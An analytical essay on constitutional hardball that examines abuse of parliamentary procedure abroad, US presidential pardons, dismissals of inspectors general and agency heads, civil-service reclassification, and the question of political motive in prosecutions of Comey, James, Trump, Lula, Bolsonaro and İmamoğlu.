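Threatening not to raise the debt limit is more dangerous than threatening a shutdown. The damage from a shutdown grows gradually, and Congress can repay employees afterwards, but a default could cause a financial crisis within days. A default would also hurt the party that threatened it, so the threat works only if the other side believes that party might be reckless enough to carry it out.

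### Tactics outside the United States

In a study for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, Rogers catalogs how governments have used parliamentary procedure to gradually weaken democratic institutions, a process known as democratic backsliding. The most common method is to abuse urgency procedures, which let a parliament skip or shorten stages of lawmaking in an emergency. In Slovakia, more than 72 percent of the bills passed in the first 100 days after Robert Fico returned as prime minister went through a fast track, including one that abolished the special prosecutor's office. In Serbia, the share of bills that used urgency procedures rose from about 42 percent before 2000 to nearly 72 percent in 2014.

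Hungary's parliament passed a bill amending the freedom of information law less than 48 hours after two members of Viktor Orbán's majority introduced it. The sponsors asked for urgent treatment a day after the introduction, and a committee considered the request for 12 minutes. Other members then had three hours to submit amendments, all of which the committee rejected in under five minutes. Parliament allotted 64 minutes to the debate and passed the bill the next morning.

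A government can also disguise its bills as private members' bills. In many parliaments, ministers have to consult the public and assess a bill's effects before they introduce it, but ordinary members don't. A minister can avoid this work by giving a finished draft to a loyal member to introduce. In Poland, private members' bills made up over 40 percent of all bills in the first full year of Law and Justice's rule, compared with 15 and 13 percent in the two previous terms. In Hungary, majority members' bills rose from 12 percent of the laws adopted in 2002–2006 to 31 percent in 2010–2014. Parliament adopted only 3 of the opposition's 533 proposals in that later term.

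Other tactics let the opposition attend but leave it less time to speak. Polish committees sometimes limited speeches to 30 seconds. Serbia's majority used up 600 minutes of a budget debate explaining more than 300 nearly identical amendments to its own bill, then withdrew most of them.

None of these numbers proves bad intent. Rogers notes that fast-tracking has also increased in countries whose democracies are not in decline. Which laws a government fast-tracks matters more. A flood or a pandemic may justify passing a law in two days, but it is hard to think of an emergency that requires abolishing a prosecutor's office that quickly. The haste is more suspicious when members of the ruling party are under investigation.

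### What majority rule can justify

Defenders of these tactics usually argue that voters elected the majority to govern. This argument is serious because an opposition that hopes to win the next election often benefits when the government fails. Rogers accepts that too much room for obstruction can paralyze a legislature and provoke the majority into cutting back the opposition's rights.

This defense works best for ending the filibuster. Senators who want to do so at the start of a new Congress cite each house's constitutional power to set its own rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Changing the Senate Cloture Rule at the Start of a New Congress* explains. Their opponents answer that the Senate is a continuing body whose existing rules carry over. Whoever is right, the change would give the next majority the same power, regardless of party. The 2013 change, for example, later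 let Republicans confirm Trump's lower-court judges without Democratic votes. One weakness of the argument is that senators from small states can form a majority while representing a minority of Americans.

Majority rule is a weak justification for what legislators did in North Carolina and Wisconsin. They had won their own seats, but the other party's candidate had just won the statewide election for governor. Majority rule also does not justify a party that controls at most one chamber threatening a shutdown or a default to get a policy it could not pass.

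It also does not explain why a majority would need to silence its opponents or act before they can respond. A government with the votes to pass a bill tomorrow will usually still have them in three weeks. By then the opposition, the press or its own members may have found something wrong with the bill, and the government would have to answer them before the vote.

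## Pardons, dismissed watchdogs and the political control of civil servants

A Senate majority leader needs votes to change how the chamber works, and a few members of his own party can stop him. A president can pardon a friend or dismiss an inspector general with only a signature, so restraint depends more on norms. But many lawyers think that limits on a president's control of the executive branch take power away from the person voters chose to run it, an objection that doesn't apply to norms in the Senate.

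### Pardons

The Constitution lets the president pardon any federal crime, though a pardon can't stop an impeachment. He can pardon people before they are charged and without giving a reason. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about dismissals, the Supreme Court used pardons as an example of a power outside Congress's control. The Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity also makes it very hard to charge a former president over a pardon, even a corrupt one.

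Two norms used to limit the pardon power. One was review by the Office of the Pardon Attorney in the Justice Department. Applicants normally wait at least five years after their conviction or release, the FBI looks into their conduct since then, and the office asks prosecutors for their views. Under the department's published regulations, this procedure is advisory and doesn't restrict the president. The other norm was that presidents should not pardon relatives, associates or people who might incriminate them, though the precedents for it are mixed.

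Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon in September 1974, a month after Nixon resigned, for any federal crime he might have committed as president. The pardon involved no application or review, but Ford explained it on television and later told a House subcommittee that he had not promised it in exchange for the presidency. In December 1992 George H. W. Bush pardoned six officials involved in the Iran-Contra affair, over secret arms sales to Iran. One was the former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger, whose trial was less than two weeks away and at which Bush might have been a witness.

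On his last day in office in 2001, Bill Clinton pardoned Marc Rich, a commodities trader who had lived abroad as a fugitive since prosecutors charged him in 1983 with tax evasion and illegal oil deals with Iran. Rich's former wife had given large sums to the Democratic Party and Clinton's presidential library. Rich's lawyers largely bypassed the pardon attorney and took the request to the White House. Prosecutors later investigated whether anyone had bought the pardon but charged nobody. Clinton published a long defense of the pardon, and prominent Democrats, including Jimmy Carter, condemned it. Both reactions suggest that Clinton had broken a convention.

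In his first term, Donald Trump pardoned Michael Flynn, Paul Manafort and Roger Stone, whom prosecutors had charged during the investigation into Trump's campaign and Russia. He also pardoned his son-in-law's father.

Joe Biden said in 2024 that he would not pardon his son Hunter, who was facing sentencing for gun and tax crimes. That December he pardoned him for any federal offense committed over a period of almost eleven years. In the last minutes of his presidency he announced pardons for five more relatives, none of whom faced charges. He also pardoned officials whom Trump and his allies had attacked, such as General Mark Milley, because he expected the new administration to pursue them. That fear was reasonable and is a fairly good justification for Milley's pardon, but it is a weaker one for the relatives' pardons, because a president can't judge impartially whether his own brother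 needs protection.

That evening Trump pardoned about 1,500 people for the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and commuted the sentences of 14 others. Many of them had assaulted police officers, and nobody had reviewed the cases through the normal process. Eight days earlier JD Vance, the incoming vice president, had said that people who committed violence that day "obviously" should not get pardons. Under the Jennings test, such a statement from Trump's own side is strong evidence that a norm existed. Most of the rioters were strangers to Trump, so a norm against pardoning associates doesn't quite cover them. But the reason for that norm applies more strongly here, because they committed their crimes while trying to keep him in office.

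In March 2025 the administration dismissed the pardon attorney, Liz Oyer, and later gave her job to Ed Martin, a political ally who had represented January 6 defendants. That October Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which had business ties to the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. In November he pardoned Rudy Giuliani and dozens of others who had helped him try to overturn the 2020 election. The courts have left all of these pardons in place because the text of the Constitution gives them almost no grounds to overturn a pardon.

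### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse inside a federal agency and reports to both its head and Congress. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, the president can remove one without proving misconduct. But since 2008 he has had to give both houses of Congress written reasons 30 days beforehand, and a 2022 amendment requires those reasons to be detailed and case-specific.

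The statute governs how a president removes inspectors general, but by norm a new president did not dismiss them all at once. Ronald Reagan did so when he took office in 1981, then rehired some after both parties complained. George H. W. Bush asked for their resignations in 1989 and then relented. Both retreats suggest that the norm existed.

On January 24, 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House emailed about 17 inspectors general, firing them immediately and citing "changing priorities". Congress did not receive the advance notice or the reasons that the law requires. Trump told reporters that this was "a very common thing to do". Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, conceded that Trump had technically broken the law but was not much troubled by it. Senator Chuck Grassley, also a Republican, asked for the missing reasons.

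The removals therefore partly broke the law, and to that extent were not constitutional hardball. Trump could have removed the same people lawfully, breaking only the norm, by sending Congress a detailed explanation and waiting 30 days.

Eight of them sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it obvious that Trump had violated the act, but she declined to reinstate them because he could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. The notice period is useful mainly because it gives Congress and the press time to object before an inspector leaves, and a ruling eight months later could not restore that opportunity. But anyone who drafted those emails could easily have learned beforehand from the statute that the dismissals were illegal.

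### From Schedule F to Schedule Policy/Career

Congress began to protect federal employees from political dismissal in 1883, when the Pendleton Act set aside about a tenth of federal posts for people hired on merit. A 1912 law allowed removal only for cause. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 strengthened the system after Nixon's aides tried to get around it. When Trump's second term began, only about 4,000 of some 2.3 million federal employees were political appointees, according to the Government Accountability Project's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in one of the lawsuits against his changes to the civil service.

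The 1978 act withholds protection from posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Officials had long understood those words to mean political appointees, whose jobs President Eisenhower separated from the career service in 1953, though their literal meaning could also cover a career economist who helps to write regulations. Schedule F, which Trump created two weeks before the 2020 election, applied the words to career staff. Biden revoked it before any agency had moved anyone into it, and in 2024 his administration issued a rule that limited the phrase to political appointees. Trump revived the plan in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued the final rule in February 2026.

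The new schedule works as follows:

1. An agency identifies career posts that it considers policy-related and proposes them to OPM.
2. The president moves posts into the schedule by executive order. As the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains, OPM's position is that the law requiring agencies to invite public comment does not apply to the president.
3. Employees stay in their jobs but lose the right to appeal a suspension, demotion or dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the body that normally hears such cases. They can't challenge the reclassification either, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026).
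4. They can still go to a district court over discrimination or retaliation. But OPM (2026) has made the employing agencies, and no longer the independent Office of Special Counsel, responsible for enforcing the ban on punishing whistleblowers.

The last step is hard to defend, because an agency that wants to get rid of a whistleblower would also be responsible for protecting that person from retaliation.

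The Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026) estimates that about 50,000 posts, or 2 percent of the federal workforce, will eventually become at-will. Trump's order of June 3, 2026 covered close to 8,000 posts, twice the number of political appointees. Wagner (2026), in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, reported that agencies had one week to reclassify them. By August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert, according to Heckman (2026), in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*.

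OPM justifies the rule as a way to make government more responsive to voters. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026), the rule also cites the president's conclusion that "policy resistance is a significant problem". Career officials can delay a policy they dislike, and existing procedures make removing them slow. But the challengers quote Vance's advice to Trump, from before he became vice president, to fire "every single midlevel bureaucrat" and "replace them with our people". That is a plan for political hiring, which goes far beyond dealing with individuals who obstruct policy.

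Two lawsuits over the plan were on hold until the final rule came out, when the challengers revived them. The Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, argues that the statutory phrase is a term of art for political appointees and that employees who had already earned protection can't lose it without a hearing. Its case was still pending in late October, when Justice Connection (2026) described its own supporting brief in *OPM’s Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees’ Constitutional Rights*. Until the courts rule, it is uncertain whether Schedule Policy/Career is hardball or simply illegal. The government has an argument based on the statute's wording, although it goes against seventy years of practice.

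### Slaughter and Cook

Congress gave the heads of many regulatory agencies more protection from removal than ordinary political appointees have. When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914, it gave the five commissioners seven-year terms and let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, over politics, and in 1935 the Supreme Court ruled the firing unlawful in *Humphrey's Executor*. Congress then created many more agencies, assuming they would have some independence, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes.

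Later presidents left these commissioners alone, but a statute and a precedent required them to, so their restraint is weak evidence of a norm. The Securities and Exchange Commission is a better example. In *Conventions of Agency Independence* (2013), the law professor Adrian Vermeule pointed out that its statute contains no limit on removal, yet presidents and Congress have treated it as independent by convention.

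In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's removal 6–3 and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove the officials who use it on his behalf, and that the first Congress accepted this in 1789. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, all of which Roberts considered executive work.

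The three dissenters thought long practice deserved weight, since dozens of agencies had such protections. Roberts answered that practice can't amend the Constitution. He compared the protections to the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions. The Court struck it down in 1983 even though Congress had adopted nearly 300 legislative veto provisions.

Yet in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which the Court decided the same day, Roberts relied heavily on tradition. Lisa Cook is a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 a housing official accused Cook of mortgage fraud, which she denies, and within days Trump announced that he had fired her. No president had fired a governor in the bank's 111 years.

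By five votes to four, the Court let Cook stay in her job while her lawsuit continues. It held that Trump should first have told her what the evidence was and given her a chance to respond. It also rejected the government's argument that the president alone decides what counts as cause. Courts will ask how serious the alleged misconduct is, whether it relates to the governor's duties, and whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. Cook could still lose her job, because the Court did not decide whether the fraud allegation was sufficient cause to remove her.

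Roberts treats the Federal Reserve differently because, he says, it continues a tradition of central banks outside the president's control that began in 1791. This fits his method, which gives great weight to what the founding generation did and little to what Congress did in the twentieth century. But the Federal Reserve also regulates commercial banks, and that work looks a lot like the FTC's.

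The two rulings had opposite effects on agency independence. At the Federal Reserve, a legal standard now supports a tradition that no president had tested. At the other agencies, independence has lost its legal support and depends on presidents choosing not to use a removal power they certainly have. Trump has already used it at several of them, including the Merit Systems Protection Board (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). The logic of *Slaughter* extends to that board too, so even civil servants who keep their right of appeal may have to appeal to people the president can fire.

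The reasoning may extend to civil servants themselves. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law professor, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil service protections. The administration has already dismissed some career employees by citing Article II, the part of the Constitution that creates the presidency, without using Schedule Policy/Career. In October 2026, Judge Jesse Furman held that such firings violate civil service law. He warned that the government's theory would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026). In June, a federal appeals court had taken the unusual step of agreeing to have all its judges hear another challenge (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). On December 4, Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s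 Article II firing of immigration judge* that one more such case could go ahead.

### The case for presidential control and the reply

The idea behind *Slaughter* is unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power. The best argument for it is democratic. Voters elect a president partly to change what the government does. If officials can refuse to carry out the new policy and keep their jobs, voters can replace the president and still get the old policy. Roberts writes that when one person is in charge, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire".

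The theory's supporters also doubt that independent officials are above politics. Roberts quotes a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenters, observed that protecting an agency from the president tends to give Congress more influence over it. Justice Neil Gorsuch adds in a concurring opinion that Humphrey seems to have owed his post more to party loyalty than to expertise. On this view, a norm against interfering with such officials protects them from the voters, and a president who breaks it is doing what he was elected to do.

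Daphna Renan's work on presidential norms suggests that a president can have full legal authority to dismiss an official and still owe the public a proper reason. Article II gives the president the executive power but contains very little about how to use it. Norms supply much of the missing guidance, such as the expectation that a president will consult lawyers before acting and will not [steer prosecutions](#) for personal reasons. They also help presidents, because courts and the public trust decisions more when they result from a regular process.

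Voters also elect Congress, which gave the FTC its powers when the law protected the commissioners. Gorsuch joined the majority but asks whether Congress would have handed over so much power had it known that presidents would come to control it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent describes the result as "an Executive Branch that Congress never dreamed of establishing". Roberts replies that the framers never dreamed of a fourth branch without a head either.

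Presidents had some control over the FTC under the old customs. Trump chose a new chair on his first day, and the previous chair, Lina Khan, soon resigned her seat, which Roberts himself calls customary. Once the Senate confirmed her replacement, Republicans would have had a three-to-two majority. Firing the two Democrats spared Trump a temporary deadlock and removed the people most likely to criticize the majority from inside the commission.

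Renan's position also has a weakness, because presidents have often changed norms for good reasons, and a practice isn't right just because it is old. The democratic argument seems strong for officials who make policy, such as FTC commissioners, and at least respectable for some senior civil servants. It is much weaker for last-day pardons, since voters can no longer punish the president who grants them.

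It also assumes that voters can find out what the government is doing. More than 50 Democratic lawmakers had to ask for details of the posts in Schedule Policy/Career because the administration had published so little (Wagner, 2026, *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency*). Inspectors general report on how an agency spends its money and treats the public, but they don't set policy. Without their reports, voters would often not know there was anything to blame the president for.

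## Investigating and prosecuting political opponents

A president can hide what the government is doing by dismissing an inspector general, but prosecuting an opponent can remove the person voters might have chosen instead of the president. Such prosecutions are the hardest cases to judge from outside because the law gives prosecutors wide discretion. They can't bring every case the evidence would support, and courts seldom ask why they chose a particular one. A politician who took bribes and one whom the government framed may face the same charge, and both will call it political. A government can also investigate an opponent out of spite and find that he did commit a crime.

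The usual norm is that prosecutors charge a politician only if they would charge anyone else on the same evidence, and that elected leaders stay out of the decision. It allows some charges against opponents because a complete ban would put politicians above the law. Mutual toleration depends on this norm, since party leaders who expect to go to prison if they lose an election have a strong reason to prevent that loss.

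### The rule on White House contacts

Watergate sent a former attorney general, John Mitchell, to prison and left many Americans doubting that the Justice Department was independent of the White House. Jimmy Carter's attorney general, Griffin Bell, responded with a new procedure, which he announced to the department's lawyers in *Independence of the Department of Justice* (1978). Members of Congress and White House staff who wanted to discuss a particular case had to go to the attorney general or one of his two top deputies. Those three would pass relevant facts and legal arguments to the officials handling the case and withhold anything improper. If they overruled those officials, they had to explain why in writing.

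Bell accepted that the president could reject his judgments, and did not claim that the law made him independent. But he thought a president should let the attorney general decide specific cases, and should dismiss him if his judgment seemed wrong. He hoped this practice would become a tradition. He said that a scandal over a dropped prosecution had brought down a government in England in the 1920s, and that the attorney general's independence there had since acquired "the status of a Constitutional rule".

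Rules that the Justice Department (1979) issued under Bell's successor, Benjamin Civiletti, left officials free to discuss legislation and general policy with the White House. Later attorneys general issued their own versions. Merrick Garland, by then Joe Biden's attorney general, issued the most recent, the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Communications with the White House* (2021). It said the department would tell the White House about a pending case only if the president needed to know for his duties and it was appropriate for law enforcement. Only a few senior people on each side could begin such a conversation, but the president was one of them, so the memo did not bar him from calling the attorney general about a case. No statute requires the policy, and any attorney general can withdraw it.

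Donald Trump's second administration had not withdrawn the Justice Department's policy on contacts with the White House by late 2025. At her confirmation hearing in January 2025, Pam Bondi promised to "follow the contacts policy", according to Senator Whitehouse's office (2025). Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Criminal Chief Pick Misspoke to Senate on White House Policy* (2025) reported that in October a nominee for a senior post told senators the department had rescinded the policy, then wrote to correct himself. The White House had meanwhile adopted its own memo, which gave the president more room to discuss cases.

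The norm is well established under the Jennings test. Attorneys general of both parties followed it for four decades, its purpose is obvious, and Bondi endorsed it when it was about to restrain her own side. Todd Blanche, who succeeded her in 2026, rejects the idea behind it. In an interview quoted in *James B. Comey Jr.'s Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2026), he said he didn't think attorneys general are independent of the president. In April he had said Americans should be "happy" that Trump was deeply involved in the department's work, according to Justice Connection's *Fact Sheet on Todd Blanche's Devastating Leadership at the Justice Department*.

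Blanche has the stronger constitutional argument. The Supreme Court's 2024 immunity ruling held that a president can't face charges over his discussions with Justice Department officials. Voters can also reasonably choose a president who wants more drug cases or fewer. But a president who picks a defendant may have a personal grudge, and Bell's rule was meant to keep such grudges out of prosecutions.

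### Proving a political motive in court

Defendants who think the government singled them out can claim selective or vindictive prosecution. A prosecution is selective if the government chose the defendant for a forbidden reason, such as race or political opinion, and did not charge others who had done the same thing. It is vindictive if the government brought charges to punish the defendant for using a legal right, such as the right to criticize the president.

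Selective prosecution is very hard to prove, mainly because of a drug case that the Supreme Court decided by eight votes to one. The defendants were Black men charged with selling crack cocaine in California. They showed that in all 24 such cases that the local public defender's office had closed in 1991, the defendant was Black. Rehnquist (1996), in *United States v. Armstrong*, held that this did not even entitle them to see the government's files. His reasoning had three steps:

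1. Courts presume that prosecutors act properly, so a defendant needs clear evidence that they did not.
2. The defendant must show both a discriminatory purpose and a discriminatory effect. To show the effect, he has to identify similar people whom the government could have charged but didn't.
3. Searching the files takes up prosecutors' time and may reveal their strategy. A defendant therefore needs "some evidence" of both elements before a court will order it.

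The best evidence about whom the government spared is usually in its own files. Rehnquist thought the defendants could have found comparable cases elsewhere, for example in state courts. That may be realistic for people charged with dealing crack, but a former FBI director has very few comparable cases to cite. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a defendant still needs comparisons when prosecutors openly admit a discriminatory purpose, which would have seemed unlikely in 1996.

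A claim of vindictive prosecution does not require a comparison with other defendants, but the defendant has to prove that ill will caused the charge. The federal appeals court that covers Virginia and North Carolina requires proof of "genuine animus" and proof that the government would not have brought the case without it. Lawfare, a legal news site, pointed out that even a record of hostility as extensive as Trump's posts may not be enough. A court can believe both that a president hates the defendant and that prosecutors had a good case.

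### James Comey and Letitia James

In September 2025 Trump addressed a social media post to "Pam", Attorney General Pam Bondi, demanding action against his adversaries. It named James Comey, the FBI director he had fired in 2017, and Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had won a civil fraud case against him. It ended "JUSTICE MUST BE SERVED, NOW!!!" Trump also wrote that he had fired Erik Siebert, the chief federal prosecutor in eastern Virginia, and told Bondi to appoint Lindsey Halligan, as Lawfare recounts. Siebert had reportedly doubted the evidence against Comey and James.

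Halligan had been one of Trump's personal lawyers and had never prosecuted a case. *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases* (Goudsward, 2026) reports that she obtained both indictments by herself within three weeks. Days before the deadline for bringing the charge, she accused Comey of lying to Congress about authorizing leaks to reporters. She accused James of committing bank fraud by misrepresenting how she would use a house in Virginia. Both denied the charges.

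In November, Judge Cameron Currie dismissed both cases because Halligan's appointment was unlawful. The attorney general may fill such a vacancy for a total of 120 days, and Siebert's interim term had already used them. Currie did not decide whether the cases were vindictive. She dismissed them without prejudice, so prosecutors could try again, as *Trump enemies, James Comey and Leticia James charges dismissed* (Gurulé, 2025) explains. They took the James case to two more grand juries in December, and both refused to indict her.

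The department also appealed, arguing that a mere "error in the title" should not have ended the cases (Naham, 2026, *Appeals court mentions Judge Cannon as Trump DOJ tries to revive Comey*). Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* reported that two of the three judges at the September 2026 hearing seemed to agree that the improper appointment was fatal to the cases.

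By then Comey faced another prosecution. In May 2025 he had posted a photo of seashells on a North Carolina beach that formed the numbers "86 47". "Eighty-six" is slang for getting rid of something, and Trump is the 47th president. Comey said he had come across the shells on a walk, and he deleted the post after people complained. In April 2026 a grand jury indicted him for threatening the president. The Justice Department maintains that "there is no serious dispute" that people could read the post as a threat, and suggests that Comey was promoting a novel, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But John Gleeson, a former federal judge and prosecutor, called the prosecution's theory "preposterous" in an expert opinion described by Lawfare, and said he had never seen anyone use "86" to mean "kill".

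The legal dispute over motive is more useful for judging other cases. The local chief prosecutor, Ellis Boyle, swore that he alone had decided to seek the indictment and that nobody had pressured him. Blanche has also denied that Trump ordered it. In his reply, Comey cites press reports that Blanche's aides told Boyle to go ahead, and argues that a prosecutor without ill will can be a "stalking horse" for someone who has it. The government answers that only Boyle's own motives count. Comey quotes the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who objects that the government "cannot have it both ways", because if the president controls every prosecutor, his motives should count too.

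Goldsmith is right, because otherwise any president could avoid the rule by giving the order through someone else. At least one court has considered who influenced the prosecutors. In 2026 a Tennessee judge found that Blanche had persuaded prosecutors to charge Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a migrant the government had wrongly deported. An appeal was pending in September. Comey's trial is due in February 2027, after the judge granted a defense request for delay (Weston, 2026, *Federal case against former FBI Director James Comey in New Bern delayed*).

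Prosecutors have pursued other critics and investigators of Trump. One in upstate New York subpoenaed records of James's lawsuits against Trump and the National Rifle Association (Hausmann, 2026, *Acting U.S. attorney was serving illegally when he subpoenaed Letitia James*), but an appeals court held in August 2026 that he too was serving unlawfully. CNN reported in May that the former CIA director John Brennan was a target of an investigation based in Fort Pierce, Florida. He denies wrongdoing. In November a judge dismissed a complaint accusing two former FBI officials of lying to Congress about Hunter Biden and called the investigation "weaponization", according to Scripps News (2026, *Judge dismisses case against former FBI officials, calls probe 'weaponization'*).

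### The prosecutions of Donald Trump

Trump's supporters see the investigations and prosecutions of his opponents as a response to what Democrats did first. Between March and August 2023, prosecutors charged Trump in four cases while he was running for president.

| Case | Prosecutor | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Alvin Bragg, an elected Democrat | Falsifying business records to hide a payment to an adult-film actress | Jury convicted him on all 34 counts in May 2024; he received no punishment |
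| Federal, Florida | Jack Smith, special counsel | Keeping classified documents and obstructing their recovery | Judge Aileen Cannon dismissed it in July 2024, holding Smith's appointment unlawful |
| Federal, Washington | Jack Smith | Conspiring to overturn the 2020 election | Smith dropped it after Trump won in 2024, because department policy bars prosecuting a sitting president |
| Georgia | Fani Willis, an elected Democrat | Racketeering to overturn the state's 2020 result | An appeals court removed Willis over a relationship with a prosecutor she had hired; her replacement dropped the case in November 2025 |

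Trump's supporters point out that two of the prosecutors were elected Democrats and the third worked for a Democratic administration. Bragg had reminded voters during his campaign how often he had helped sue Trump, and James had promised to take him to court. Garland appointed Smith three days after Trump announced his candidacy, and Smith pressed for trials before the election. The New York Times had reported that Biden privately thought Trump should face prosecution.

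These complaints are strongest in the New York case. Federal prosecutors had convicted Trump's lawyer Michael Cohen over the same payment, but neither they nor Bragg's predecessor had charged Trump. Falsifying records is normally a misdemeanor in New York, but Bragg charged it as a felony by arguing that Trump did it to conceal a breach of a rarely used election law. A jury found the facts proved, but it is fair to doubt that Bragg would have brought the case against an unknown businessman.

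The record in the federal cases is different. The National Archives spent months asking for missing papers before it involved the Justice Department. In June 2022 Trump's representative certified that a search had turned up everything, and two months later the FBI found about a hundred more classified documents. In the election case, much of the evidence came from Republican officials and Trump's own staff. The judge in that case rejected Trump's claim of vindictive prosecution, finding "no indication" that Biden had shared his private feelings with the department. The department now cites that ruling in its case against Comey, whose lawyers respond that Trump stated his feelings publicly.

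Attorney General Merrick Garland said he appointed Jack Smith as special counsel, outside the Justice Department's normal chain of command, because Trump was running for president and Biden planned to run too. That explanation is reasonable, but Garland could still overrule Smith, and a special counsel can't remove the suspicion that the government wants to convict its main rival.

### Brazil and Turkey

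In 2017 the Brazilian judge Sergio Moro convicted the former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of accepting a beachfront apartment as a bribe. An appeals court upheld the conviction, and Lula went to prison in April 2018. He was leading the polls for that year's presidential election but could not run. Jair Bolsonaro won and made Moro his justice minister. In 2019 The Intercept published private messages in which Moro had coached the prosecutors. The Supreme Court annulled Lula's convictions in 2021 because he had been tried in the wrong court, and then found that Moro had been biased. Neither ruling established that Lula was innocent. He beat Bolsonaro in the 2022 election.

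In September 2025 a panel of Brazil's Supreme Court voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of plotting a coup after his 2022 election defeat, and sentenced him to more than 27 years. His supporters had good reason to object to the judges. One was Lula's former lawyer, another was his former justice minister, and the judge in charge, Alexandre de Moraes, was allegedly a target the plotters meant to kill. But former commanders of the army and air force testified that Bolsonaro had discussed with them a decree to overturn the result. Neither had any reason to help Lula, so the evidence for the conviction seems much easier to defend than the choice of judges.

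In Turkey, the police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the opposition mayor of Istanbul, on March 19, 2025, four days before his party was due to name him its candidate for president. His university had canceled his degree the day before the arrest, and Turkish presidents must have a degree. The chief prosecutor, a former deputy justice minister under President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, later charged more than 400 people with corruption and sought over 2,000 years in prison for İmamoğlu. The government says the courts are independent. Some of the allegations could be true, since Istanbul awards huge contracts. But the loss of his degree, which had nothing to do with corruption, would keep him off the ballot even if a court acquitted him.

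### Signs of a political case

In 1940 Robert Jackson, then attorney general, warned that there are so many crimes on the books that a prosecutor who starts with a person can usually find something to charge them with. When an accusation fails and an unrelated one soon replaces it, as happened to Comey, investigators probably started with the person. This inference can be wrong, because some people commit several crimes. Police who couldn't prove Al Capone's murders were right to look at his taxes. Trump's supporters can apply the same reasoning to the four cases against him, which covered three different subjects.

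A leader's order is stronger evidence, especially in writing. But a leader may not need to give one, because ambitious subordinates can guess what the leader wants. A leader may also publicly demand a prosecution that is legally sound. Trump had long wanted to see his former adviser John Bolton in prison, and in October 2025 prosecutors charged Bolton with mishandling classified information. The investigation had reportedly gained strength under Biden, and career prosecutors brought the charges. We can infer little from Trump's hostility about whether Bolton broke the law.

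*Armstrong* requires defendants to show that comparable people were not prosecuted, and observers outside a courtroom can apply the same test more flexibly. A conservative activist posted "86 46" when Biden was the 46th president, and nobody charged him. Biden had kept classified papers, and the special counsel Robert Hur declined to charge him in 2024. Hur noted that Biden had cooperated, while Trump had allegedly refused to return documents and obstructed the investigation. Trump's supporters reply that Hur also thought a jury would see Biden as a forgetful old man. Almost any two cases differ in some way that an advocate can use to explain unequal treatment. Sometimes no comparable case exists, as when a president plots a coup.

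Replacing a prosecutor who declined to bring a case is among the clearest signs of a political prosecution, because the government has overridden someone who knew the evidence. But new presidents routinely appoint their own chief prosecutors, so a replacement matters mainly when it follows a refusal. Dismissals can also frighten prosecutors who work on other cases. According to Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, the department fired James Comey's daughter Maurene by email in July 2025, after almost ten years of excellent reviews. She blamed Trump's feud with her father, Carter (2026) reports in *Judge rules Maurene Comey's firing by Trump admin was illegal*. Her former colleagues may have feared the same treatment long before Furman ruled the firing illegal.

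An indictment is weak evidence of guilt, because a federal grand jury hears only the prosecutor's side and needs only probable cause. Federal grand juries refused to indict in 11 of about 162,000 cases in 2010, so it is remarkable that they refused to indict Letitia James twice in a week. Local politics could partly explain the refusals, since northern Virginia votes heavily Democratic. It could also have influenced the Manhattan jury in Trump's case, since he won only about an eighth of the vote there in 2020.

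Judges give reasons, which makes their behavior easier to assess. Currie and Cannon dismissed cases because of how the government had appointed the prosecutor, and neither decided whether the case was political. Rulings on motive are more informative, but judges can have political views too. The judge who dismissed the complaint against the two FBI officials ended his final ruling with a jab at Trump, according to Raw Story's *Judge takes parting shot as Trump case tossed* (2026). That made it easier for the government's supporters to dismiss his reasoning.

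## Predicting whether a breach will be answered in kind

Donald Trump's supporters defend the prosecutions of his critics as a response to the four cases against him. If they are right, anyone who judged those cases in 2023 should have counted the likely response among their drawbacks. Nobody can predict such responses with much confidence, but game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, breaks the question into smaller ones that an observer can try to answer.

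### Why a norm can hold without an enforcer

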